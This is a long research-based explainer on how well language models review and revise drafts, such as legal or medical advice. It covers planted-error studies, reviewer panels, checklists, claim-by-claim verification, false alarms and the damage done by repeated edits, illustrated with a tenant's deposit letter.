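A weak reviewer can write a fluent assessment of a draft without checking anything. In one of Tanveer's examples, Llama-3.1-8B praised a solution and restated its steps, although the solution's answer was 6 and the correct answer was 133. Llama's reviews roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed per problem and changed none of the 100 answers. Llama had returned mostly empty text when given a longer version of the prompt, so its exact behaviour depends on the setup.

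Song's lightest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than that but found only 20% of the planted errors per review when it had the original request, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4. Its findings were slightly more likely than GPT-5.4's to match a planted error. A short list of findings from a light reviewer may therefore be worth reading, but an empty list is weak evidence that the draft has no errors.

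Small models can differ widely in how leniently they review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 research papers. Gemini's Flash model rated 96% of them "weak accept" or higher, while Claude's Haiku model did so for 7%. The two developers' larger models leaned the same way as their small ones. Switching reviewers may therefore raise or lower a draft's rating sharply even if the draft hasn't changed.

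A harsh verdict isn't a sign of careful checking. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for all of them, and another for 17.5%. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of the published articles may have real weaknesses, but it's hard to learn much from a reviewer that recommends major revision or rejection for every article.

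### Panels of several models

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. They compared the results with the reviews and decisions people recorded at the time.

Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other people's did. But the eight models together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even the combined reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers named.

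Letting the models read one another's reviews didn't solve this. Their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues also had nine models make the final decision on papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. That comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, since the conferences had based their decisions on them. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

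The study measures agreement with people, who can be wrong about a paper. Its main count of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for valid problems that only they noticed. The study is therefore better evidence that AI reviewers resemble each other than that they review badly.

Panels look much better at finding definite mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information from the papers. Advice often fails by omission too, so a long combined list of findings can still lack the most important one. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when a user combines lists.

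Having other models vote on the findings can remove some false alarms, but their votes are less reliable than they may seem. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed closely on whether a review had caught a known error, with correlations of at least 0.90. A second panel, which used a different Google model, judged whether other reported problems were real without an answer key. Its members agreed much less, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58.

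### Same-model and mixed review in software teams

Anthropic's Claude Code team, which makes a programming tool, relies heavily on same-model review. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang say the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo.

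*Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by an engineer who writes as paddo, summarises the process. Claude first runs the tests, and a fresh session reviews the change. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Between June and September, the number of completed changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Those figures cover the whole process, including tests and human approval, so they don't measure how well Claude reviews its own work.

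paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, and that votes from copies of one model aren't independent. In paddo's own tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any developer succeeded.

To see what a second model adds, paddo searched five weeks of logs for changes that Claude had reviewed before Codex, Grok or Gemini did. Of the 51 second reviews, 45 found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and 29 found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

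The log shows that second reviews found real bugs that the first review missed, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that came from changing the model. Another Claude review might have found many of the same bugs, and so might a first review at a higher effort setting than the medium one paddo used. Some of the bugs were new because the code had changed between the two reviews, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 serious findings. Claude also decided which findings were real, so an error Claude shares with the other models could have passed as a confirmed bug.

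### Choosing a reviewer for advice

None of these experiments used a client's question about law, medicine or money. On the available evidence, the most reasonable choice is a leading model from another developer, given the client's facts and the draft in a fresh session. For a second review, the user could open another fresh session with the original model or the outside one, since Song's results don't clearly favour either. If the user wants several opinions, each reviewer should finish before seeing what the others wrote.

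Using an outside model also means sending the client's facts to another company, so the user may first need to get permission or remove names.

Disagreement between two reviewing models shows the user what to check. If one accepts the tenant's 30-day deadline and the other disputes it, the user knows to check the local rule before sending the letter. The user should still check the rule when both accept the deadline, because both models may have learned the same wrong number.

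## Giving the reviewer a checklist, sources and tests

A review improves most when the reviewer has something outside the model to check the draft against, such as a checklist of what the answer needs, a source for each claim or a test with a definite result. For example, a reviewer with the text of the local law can correct the tenant's deadline even if every available model has learned the wrong one. These aids mainly help the reviewer find faults, which is often harder for a model than fixing one that someone has pointed out.

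### Finding a fault and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.87% of the time.

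When the researchers then told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from that point, it could often reach the right answer. The procedure did little damage to answers that were already right.

Those models are now very old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that later models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

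A useful finding therefore has to include more than "this is wrong". In Tanveer's experiment, a rejected wrong answer often became a different wrong answer. A finding such as "The letter gives a 30-day deadline, but the statute gives another" leaves the model much less to work out.

### How much a list of missed criteria helps

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between finding flaws and fixing them in answers to difficult written questions. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields. Mathematics makes up 32% and law 14%, including essay questions from the California Bar Exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. For most problems, models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers corrected it.

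Each of 34 models had up to five turns, the first for an initial answer and the rest for revisions. In the unguided version, the researchers asked the model to keep improving its answer unless there was nothing left to improve. In the guided version, they listed the criteria that the previous answer had missed. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against the criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

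| Model | First answer | Unguided, after five turns | Guided, after one revision | Guided, after five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 (0.2 if calculated from the rounded scores). With guidance, most of the commercial and larger open models improved greatly, but small models such as Llama-3.1-8B often couldn't use the feedback.

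GPT-5's lower guided score probably has little to do with how well it uses feedback. Lee and colleagues report in their appendix that, at the end, 79.0% of its answers passed and its answers met 81.1% of their criteria on average, so the failed answers must have met only about 10% of theirs. Many may have been blank or incomplete because of the 10,000-token output limit.

Unguided revision also did some harm that the pass rate doesn't capture. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed more often after revising, but the average share of criteria it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 60.7% to 56.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 44.8% to 34.5%. These models were removing or spoiling good material in answers that had never passed. In advice, a revision could drop a correct warning from a letter that still has other faults.

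Lee and colleagues gave two models the whole checklist without saying which criteria they had missed, to test whether the models had trouble finding faults or fixing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. Naming the missed criteria raised the scores further, to 94.7% and 69.7%, but most of the gain came from telling the models what a good answer had to contain.

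The models in this test wrote their first answers without the checklist. Giving it to them at the start might have produced some of the gain without any revision, as Huang and colleagues found with Self-Refine's concept-coverage task.

#### When the checklist is incomplete

In a partly guided version, the researchers used only half of each checklist for feedback. On a problem with ten criteria, the feedback covered only five, and the model had to find any other faults itself. Models dealt well with the faults named in the feedback but still struggled with the rest. A tenant who asks the reviewer to check the deadline and the repainting charge shouldn't expect the review to mention that the letter also ignores the cleaning charge.

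This is a reason to end a checklist by asking what else is missing, but not to rely on the answer.

#### The law results

Unguided revision looked most promising in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. But for GPT-5, revision worked poorly in law and better in mathematics and statistics.

The test has 142 law problems, so the two gains amount to about 11 and 7 more passing answers. A second pass may help with bar essays because the question contains all the facts and candidates earn credit for covering every legal issue those facts raise. A model that rereads the question can find an issue it skipped. Rereading a client's incomplete message may help less.

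#### Why the guided scores are too optimistic for advice

The feedback in the guided version came from someone who already had the answer, and some criteria contain the answer. In one ecology problem, the task is to pick the three correct groups of examples out of eight, and one criterion is that the response lists "1, 4, and 8", so telling a model that it missed that criterion gives it the solution.

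GPT-4.1 decided both which criteria to send back and whether the revision met them. A model could therefore raise its score by matching GPT-4.1's judgments, even where they were wrong. In a separate check, GPT-4.1's marks agreed with human judgments 90% of the time.

Experts with doctorates approved 96.1% of the 854 criteria they examined, but Lee and colleagues' breakdown of those criteria by field doesn't include law. We therefore can't infer much about the bar-exam checklists from the approval rate.

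The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may find more faults unaided. Each model started from the same first answers in both versions, so the gap between the versions is still informative. A user without an answer key can expect a result between the two, depending on how good a checklist they can build.

### Building a checklist without an answer key

A checklist for advice can come from the rules that govern the question, the client's facts and the comments that experts have made on similar work. For the tenant, it might look like this:

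| Source | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| Local deposit law | Give the correct deadline and the date it runs from |
| Local deposit law | Explain whether the landlord must provide an itemised list |
| The tenant's message | Deal with cleaning and repainting separately |
| The tenant's message | Use the right amount and the right move-out date |
| A housing adviser's past comments | Ask for the inventory and photographs before demanding the full deposit |

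A clinical guideline can likewise supply criteria, such as the maximum dose, the conditions that rule out a drug and the symptoms that need urgent care. The patient's age, other medicines and medical history determine which apply.

Writing the checklist before reading the draft makes sense because someone who starts from the draft will tend to list the points it already covers, and omissions are the faults reviewers miss most easily. A model can turn a statute or guideline into criteria in a separate session, but each criterion should quote the passage it comes from so the user can check it.

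#### Separate criteria against a general critique

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) compared a checklist with an open-ended critique, using the same model for every step. The tasks were to write short programs that combine several software tools, for example to plan a trip. In the checklist method, the model turned the task and the tools' documentation into a list of requirements. It then marked each requirement as passed or failed, explained the failures and revised the program, for at most five rounds. The list stayed fixed so that the model couldn't make the task easier by changing the requirements.

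In one example, the program was supposed to find a hotel without a pool, so it passed "-pool" to the booking tool as a preference. The tool's documentation didn't allow this, but the tool would have accepted it without an error message. The check caught the mistake, and the revised program filtered the results itself.

The table shows the average success rate across seven models.

| Method | Tasks solved |
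|---|---|
| One attempt without review | 62% |
| Open-ended critique and revision (Self-Refine) | 64% |
| Running the program and revising from the result | 74% |
| Revision with one general checklist | 78% |
| Revision with a checklist written for the task | 86% |

Open-ended critique made five of the seven models worse than a single attempt. A general checklist did much better on average, and a specific one did better still. Most of the gain came in the first round, and it didn't require a second model as the reviewer. When GPT-4.1 wrote the programs, the success rate was 85.2% with GPT-4.1 as the reviewer and 86.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

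The checklist even worked better than running the program, because many mistakes produced a wrong result without an error message. A professional letter can also be wrong without an obvious sign, for example when the arithmetic is correct and the citation is valid but the letter uses the wrong client's circumstances.

The method did not clearly improve results on a simpler test where most tasks needed only one tool call. It probably helps most when several parts of an answer have to fit together, such as a contract's notice period, payment dates and termination clause.

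#### When the reference document is wrong

A checklist can also make a good draft worse. LeVine and colleagues tested this by damaging the tools' documentation in two ways and measuring GPT-4o's success rate.

When the last quarter, half or three-quarters of each tool's description was cut, the success rate without review fell from 71.3% to between 35.2% and 37.7%. With the checklist, it was between 55.0% and 59.2%. The remaining information was still available for the checklist.

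They then restored the descriptions but replaced the names of the tools' inputs with wrong ones. The checklist reduced success from 60.0% without review to 42.1%, because the model had copied the wrong names into its requirements and then put them into programs that had used the right ones.

An outdated statute could have the same effect. If the deadline changed last year and the checklist contains the old one, the reviewer will mark a correct letter as wrong, and a high score will show only that the letter agrees with the old law. The user should check that a source is current and applies to the client before turning it into criteria. If a revision changes a statement to match the source, the user may also want to ask why the first draft differed.

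#### Learning criteria from experts' comments

Many professional standards aren't written down, but experts reveal them when they comment on drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a checklist from past comments on particular passages. The model then used the checklist to predict those comments, compared its predictions with the real ones and rewrote the criteria that had caused wrong predictions.

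Each criterion included an example and explained when it applied, what concern to raise and how it differed from similar criteria. The checklist for research proposals grew from five items to nine when it was refined. The additions included a warning about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

The researchers tested the checklists by revising deliberately poor, model-written drafts in six fields. After three rounds, the drafts met 3.41 more reference criteria on average without a checklist, 4.03 more with the first learned checklist and 4.30 more with the refined one. Revision without a checklist therefore accounted for most of the improvement, which is unsurprising given how poor the drafts were. The checklists gave no benefit in the education tasks.

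These results also came from an artificial setting. A model wrote the expert comments in the six fields from existing checklists, so they were probably more consistent than comments from a busy lawyer or doctor. Anyone who tries this with real comments should ask the expert to correct the resulting list.

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 critiques of model-written company briefs from 411 finance and business professionals. A model then used the critiques to revise the briefs. In a blind test on 50 questions, 100 other professionals gave the best original briefs an average of 6.87 out of 10 and the revised versions 7.33.

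The written comments may not have been essential. When the model was told only which brief the experts had preferred, its revisions averaged 7.29. The difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. On 18 of the 50 questions, the original had the highest average rating of the three versions.

The weakest originals gained up to four points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Chance probably explains part of this, because each question had only about ten ratings. Some originals scored highly by luck, so an equally good revision would look worse. Ratings for briefs on compliance and legal matters also fell, from 7.73 to 7.22 with the comments, but that comparison rests on 37 evaluations.

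In a pilot, the most common requests in these comments were for better headings (20% of evaluations) and for summaries or tables (18%), compared with 13% for sources. A checklist based only on such comments would therefore improve the presentation more than the facts. Ling and colleagues likewise recommend their method for judging how useful and clear a text is, and advise separate checks where facts or figures must be exact.

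#### Harm to the rest of the answer

A revision that satisfies one criterion can make the answer worse on another. *CriticGen* (2026) compared answers before and after revisions aimed at a single criterion. Mistral-7B, a small model, improved 56.7% of answers on that criterion and made 27.4% of them worse. The paper's own model, trained to give feedback and revise in this way, improved 73.2% and made 6.7% worse.

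Even the better figure excludes any damage to the rest of the answer, because the comparison covered only the criterion the model was trying to satisfy. The user should therefore apply the whole checklist again after each revision, including the items the draft had already met.

### Checking one claim at a time

A checklist helps the reviewer notice what is missing. The reviewer can also split the draft into separate claims and check each one to find false statements.

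In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification, a well-known form of this. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its claims, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. A model that can see its draft may repeat it when answering the questions. But the model still answers from memory, so it can make the same mistake again.

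In CRITIC, also from 2023, Zhibin Gou and colleagues had the model check its draft with outside tools, such as a search engine for facts and a program for calculations. The critique could then include information that the model didn't have when it wrote the draft.

Research has since moved towards the second approach. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost every new system it covers ties its critique to an outside signal, such as a search result or a program's output. This reflects what researchers choose to build, and doesn't by itself show how well the methods work for advice.

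#### How to do it

The user first asks for a list of every statement in the draft that could be true or false, one per line. The tenant's draft contains at least four: the landlord had 30 days, the deadline has passed, a landlord can't charge for repainting, and the tenant can use the small claims court.

Each claim then goes into its own session with the relevant source. The question "What deadline does this law set, and when does it start?" is better than "Is the 30-day deadline correct?" because it doesn't suggest an answer. The model should quote the passage it relies on and be allowed to answer that the source doesn't settle the question. Without the tenant's location, nobody can tell which law applies, so the deadline stays unconfirmed.

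Figures need to be recalculated from the client's own facts. For the tenant, that means counting the days from the date the legal period begins, which may not be the move-out date. A spreadsheet or calculator is safer for this than another model's opinion, and the user should also check the inputs.

The user has to open every citation and confirm that the document exists, supports the statement, is still in force and applies to this client. A real statute from the wrong state would pass the first two checks.

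Only claims that fail should go back for revision, each with the passage or calculation that shows the problem. Claims that nobody could confirm belong in a separate list, so that the model doesn't treat a lack of evidence as proof that they're wrong.

#### More checks also mean more false alarms

There is some evidence that work is easier to check in smaller pieces. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 located mistakes 39.8% of the time when it judged a whole solution at once and 52.87% when it judged each step separately. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also found that models could locate errors more precisely when their reasoning was divided into clearly separate steps. That study used the combined verdicts of other models as its standard, so it may have missed errors they all share.

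But Tyen and colleagues also found that models reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. They attribute this to the extra checks, each of which is another chance to raise a false objection. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to 3% of true claims. If a letter contains 20 true claims and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false objection (1 − 0.97^20).

Sources reduce this problem only if they are relevant, as the search results in *Return or Revise?* showed. For each objection, the user should therefore look for a quoted passage that contradicts the draft. If there isn't one, the original wording can stay until someone has checked it.

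Checking every claim takes time, so it makes sense to start with those that would do the most harm if wrong. In the tenant's case, the reviewer would check the deadline before the sentence about keeping a polite tone.

### When the feedback is exact

Even a correct and complete list of faults doesn't guarantee a correct revision. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requirements that a program can check perfectly. Some tasks required an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular places, or set the number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length.

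After each draft, the program reported every remaining fault to the model, such as that the text was 12 words too long. Each of 19 models could revise up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
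| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two best models almost always succeeded, so exact feedback is enough for them on this kind of task. Many others failed despite having perfect information. Larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B slightly outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version on average.

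The weaker models made different kinds of errors. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when shortening a text and added too little when lengthening one. Another Qwen model typically left the length unchanged when the required correction was small.

Depending on the type of task, between 78.7% and 90.2% of failed attempts contained a draft identical to an earlier one. When two small models repeated a draft, the researchers removed the earlier conversation and kept only the task, the current draft and the feedback. This made the models 42.2 and 49.2 percentage points more likely to produce something new, but raised final success by only 10.8 and 5.0 points. On other tasks and models, removing the conversation sometimes increased repetition. A fresh session may be worth trying when a fault keeps coming back, but editing the sentence by hand is more reliable.

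Leading models can also have trouble correcting their errors when the task is harder than adjusting a text. *CCTU* (2026) tested models that had to use software tools under many restrictions and gave them detailed feedback whenever they broke one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, and every other model corrected fewer than 60%. Turning on extended reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

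Advice can need both kinds of correction. Replacing a wrong date is similar to the word-count tasks, and a leading model will probably manage it. But if the model learns that local law allows a charge for repainting, it has to change the amount the tenant demands, the evidence to collect and perhaps the decision to go to court. The user should recheck those parts as well as the corrected sentence.

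## How many cycles to run and when to stop

Rechecking a revision easily turns into another cycle, and a model asked for more faults will usually supply some. For most advice, one full cycle and a check of the changed passages is a sensible limit. A further cycle makes sense if the user has new information or has confirmed a fault that the revision didn't fix.

### What changes from one cycle to the next

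The break-even formula treats every cycle alike, but the first cycle has usually removed the most obvious faults. The second critique has fewer real faults to find, and they are harder to spot, so a larger share of its objections is likely to be wrong. Each rewrite could also remove something that was right, especially qualifications, because words such as "usually" look unnecessary when the goal is a clearer letter.

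In this invented example, a model revises two sentences of the tenant's advice three times. Deletions are struck through and additions are in bold.

| Cycle | Reviewer's objection | Marked-up revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The draft has no basis for a 30-day deadline, and its claim about repainting is too broad | The landlord ~~had 30 days and has~~ **may have** missed the deadline**, which depends on local law**. A landlord can't charge for repainting **if the walls show only ordinary wear**. |
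| 2 | The wording is long and hesitant | The landlord ~~may have~~ **has** missed the deadline~~, which depends on local law~~. A landlord can't charge for repainting ~~if the walls show only ordinary wear~~. |
| 3 | The deadline needs a qualification, and the tenant needs expert evidence | The landlord ~~has~~ **may have** missed the deadline**, which depends on local law**. A landlord can't charge for repainting. **Hire a surveyor to inspect the walls.** |

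After three cycles, the sentence about the deadline is back to what it was after the first, and the condition about ordinary wear is gone. Hiring a surveyor is a poor idea, since the tenant moved out six weeks ago and the dispute is over $1,200. Someone who read only the final version would probably miss all of this.

### More reviews, more false alarms

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether further reviews help, again using the 30 Korean texts with five planted errors each. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every text in a fresh session. In three of the four conditions, a second fresh session then reviewed the text alone, with the first reviewer's questions, or with those questions and their answers. The table gives averages per text, and the rows for two reviews combine both reviewers' lists.

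| Reviews | Planted errors found | False findings | Repeats of an error already found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Two, second sees the text only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |
| Two, second also sees questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Two, second also sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |

With questions and answers, false findings rose by 62%, while planted errors found rose by 15%. The second review added about nine false findings for every new planted error it found. It found no new planted errors in half of the texts. In a pilot on ten texts, a third round lowered F1 further.

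Song's explanation is that reviewers invent faults once they run out of easy ones to find. That can't explain the text-only condition, where the second reviewer had no way of knowing about the first. The second reviewer added 4.47 false findings per text, slightly fewer than a first review produced. More likely, it was about as good as the first reviewer and mostly found the same real errors, which count only once, while its false findings added to the total.

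Some of the reviewers that saw the questions and answers criticised the answers instead of the text, and telling them not to do so helped only a little. This is another reason to keep earlier discussion out of a review session.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the decline a user would see, because it counts repeated reports of the same error against precision. If the user merges the repeats, precision falls from about 34% with one review to 26% with two, instead of from 30% to 20%. Some "false" findings could also be real faults that nobody planted, although Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found none.

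In the later paper on outside reviewers, Song declined to rely on the conclusions of this study and two other early ones. Song also wrote there that the extra round did not improve recall, although the original figures show a rise from 52.9% to 60.7%. A second list plausibly contains mostly false alarms, but the exact figure of 62% shouldn't carry much weight.

### Repairs to work that has no fault

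False alarms do no damage until someone acts on them. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested what happens when a model acts on every false alarm. The study used 20 programming-contest problems and submissions from 40 people for each, typically about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the contest's hidden tests.

Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, then repeatedly reviewed and edited each program. They were told that the program might or might not contain bugs, but were given no test results, earlier versions or description of the problem it was meant to solve. In one version of the experiment they rewrote the whole program each time, and in the other they replaced a single passage or answered "None" if they found no bug.

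The researchers measured harm and recovery rates for a single step. The damage rate is the share of steps from a correct program that broke it, and the repair rate is the share of steps from an incorrect program that fixed it. The table gives both in percent, with the models on their most predictable setting.

| Model and type of edit | Damage, correct at the start | Repair, correct at the start | Damage, incorrect at the start | Repair, incorrect at the start |
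|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | 29.3 | 6.2 | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini, whole program | 16.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen, one passage | 42.4 | 4.1 | 44.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, whole program | 9.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

The rates 0.424 and 0.041 come from Qwen's single-passage edits to programs that were correct at the start. Qwen had broken every incorrect program in those runs, so 0.041 is the rate at which a step repaired an error Qwen had introduced earlier. Qwen's repair rate for faulty programs written by people was 0.004.

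Pipeline Mag's *The Repair Loop Has No Brakes* (2026) describes the first pair of rates as roughly ten working programs broken for every one repaired, but that doesn't follow, because the two rates are shares of different groups. Still, the damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of 16 combinations, counting a second, more random setting, though some of the gaps were tiny.

Many runs never settled on one program. In one, Gemini removed "+ 1" from a length calculation, added it back in the next step, and gave a reason each time. Some of these runs alternated endlessly between a correct program and an incorrect one.

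Leading models would probably do better, especially if they knew what the program was for. But the set-up resembles what people do when they paste a letter into a new session without the client's question and ask the model to fix whatever is wrong.

### What repeated rewriting loses

A revision can also damage passages that nobody criticised. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* on long reports with citations, which are closer to expert advice than code is. Five research agents (systems that search the web and write up what they find) each wrote a report, then revised it in response to a request to add missing content, change the format, or simply reflect and revise. A model graded the reports before and after revision against criteria that experts had written for each question.

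The agents made over 90% of the changes that the requests asked for. But 16% to 28% of the criteria that a report had at least partly met scored lower after revision, depending on the agent. When the request was only to reflect and revise, the range was 8.5% to 20.5%, and just one agent clearly improved its coverage of the question. After that request, the share of the Perplexity agent's cited claims that the sources supported fell by more than 55 percentage points on every set of questions.

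Over as many as four revisions, even the best agents kept disrupting unrelated passages and undoing earlier edits. Neither more careful instructions nor a separate revising agent solved the problem. Some of the measured loss may come from inconsistent grading, because the grading model had to mark each criterion as absent, partial or complete. Still, the agents could search the web throughout, so access to outside information doesn't by itself protect what a draft already contains.

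In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) followed documents through many more edits. They used pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them, so any difference from the original is an error. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. The table shows the percentage of the original that the three best models preserved.

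| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

About 80% of the loss came from occasional pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, rather than from gradual decline. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, so a document could keep its length and structure and still be wrong. Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those ten times as long.

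These edits were much more demanding than correcting a date, and Laban and colleagues found that local changes were easier than reorganising a document. Newer models may also lose less. The figures are a reason for caution about repeatedly restructuring a long contract or report, but they are weak evidence about the effect of two small corrections to a tenant's letter.

Light edits to short texts seem much safer. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 research abstracts ten times each, with instructions to keep every claim and number. On the most predictable setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth only 0.03%. A Gemini model compared versions of ten of the abstracts, chose the last one every time and found no loss of meaning. It may have missed small changes, though, because when Laban and colleagues used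 a model to judge their documents, it detected only part of what their specialised comparisons found.

### Another cycle or a new draft

Some loops benefit from extra rounds. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a small model wrote eight separate solutions to a mathematics problem, then continued, criticised and corrected each one four times without any outside signal. The most common final answer was selected. Over the four rounds, the selected answers kept changing from wrong to right, and few changed from right to wrong.

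The gains over a vote among eight unrevised solutions varied widely. On one set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.6% for a model that specialises in mathematics, and from 29.4% to 58.0% for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Corrections to any single solution were unreliable, but the vote cancelled many of the bad ones, which can't happen when a user revises one letter four times.

Critiques also explain little of the largest gain. When Bilal and colleagues left out the critique and kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, a size at which more readable answers can look like better reasoning, according to *The Calibration Floor*. The full method also needs 104 model calls, compared with eight for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues showed that extra solutions tend to repeat the same few approaches, but they didn't test whether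 104 new solutions would have done as well as the full method.

Another test on models of similar size found less benefit from self-written feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (*More Yap Less Meaning*, 2026) showed models the right answers to questions they had got wrong and had them write hints that didn't reveal those answers. When the models tried again with their own hints, overall accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, even though they couldn't lose any answers they already had right.

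More rounds looked useful with a stronger model and an outside signal. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 built simple prediction programs for nine scientific datasets. A score of 0 matches a trivial guess, and 1 matches the published deep learning method. In every round, the model ran its program and scored it on data it had set aside, so it learned whether a change had helped.

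| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.88 |
| Best of five independent attempts | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Revision for up to five hours, at most 50 rounds | 0.96 |

None of the longer methods was significantly better than a single attempt. The comparison between revising and starting again also favours revision, because the revising models could read documentation that often included the published score, while the researchers had removed such details for the independent attempts. It therefore doesn't show that revising is better, and Tao and colleagues also found no general advantage for reviewing over a new attempt.

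Whether to correct a draft or start again depends on what is wrong with it. If the tenant's letter has one wrong date, correcting it leaves the rest intact. If the letter rests on a mistaken view of the dispute, it is better to use the next request for a new draft in a fresh session, which won't inherit that view. The user can then compare the two drafts claim by claim. Two drafts are too few for a majority vote, but a point that appears in only one of them is worth checking.

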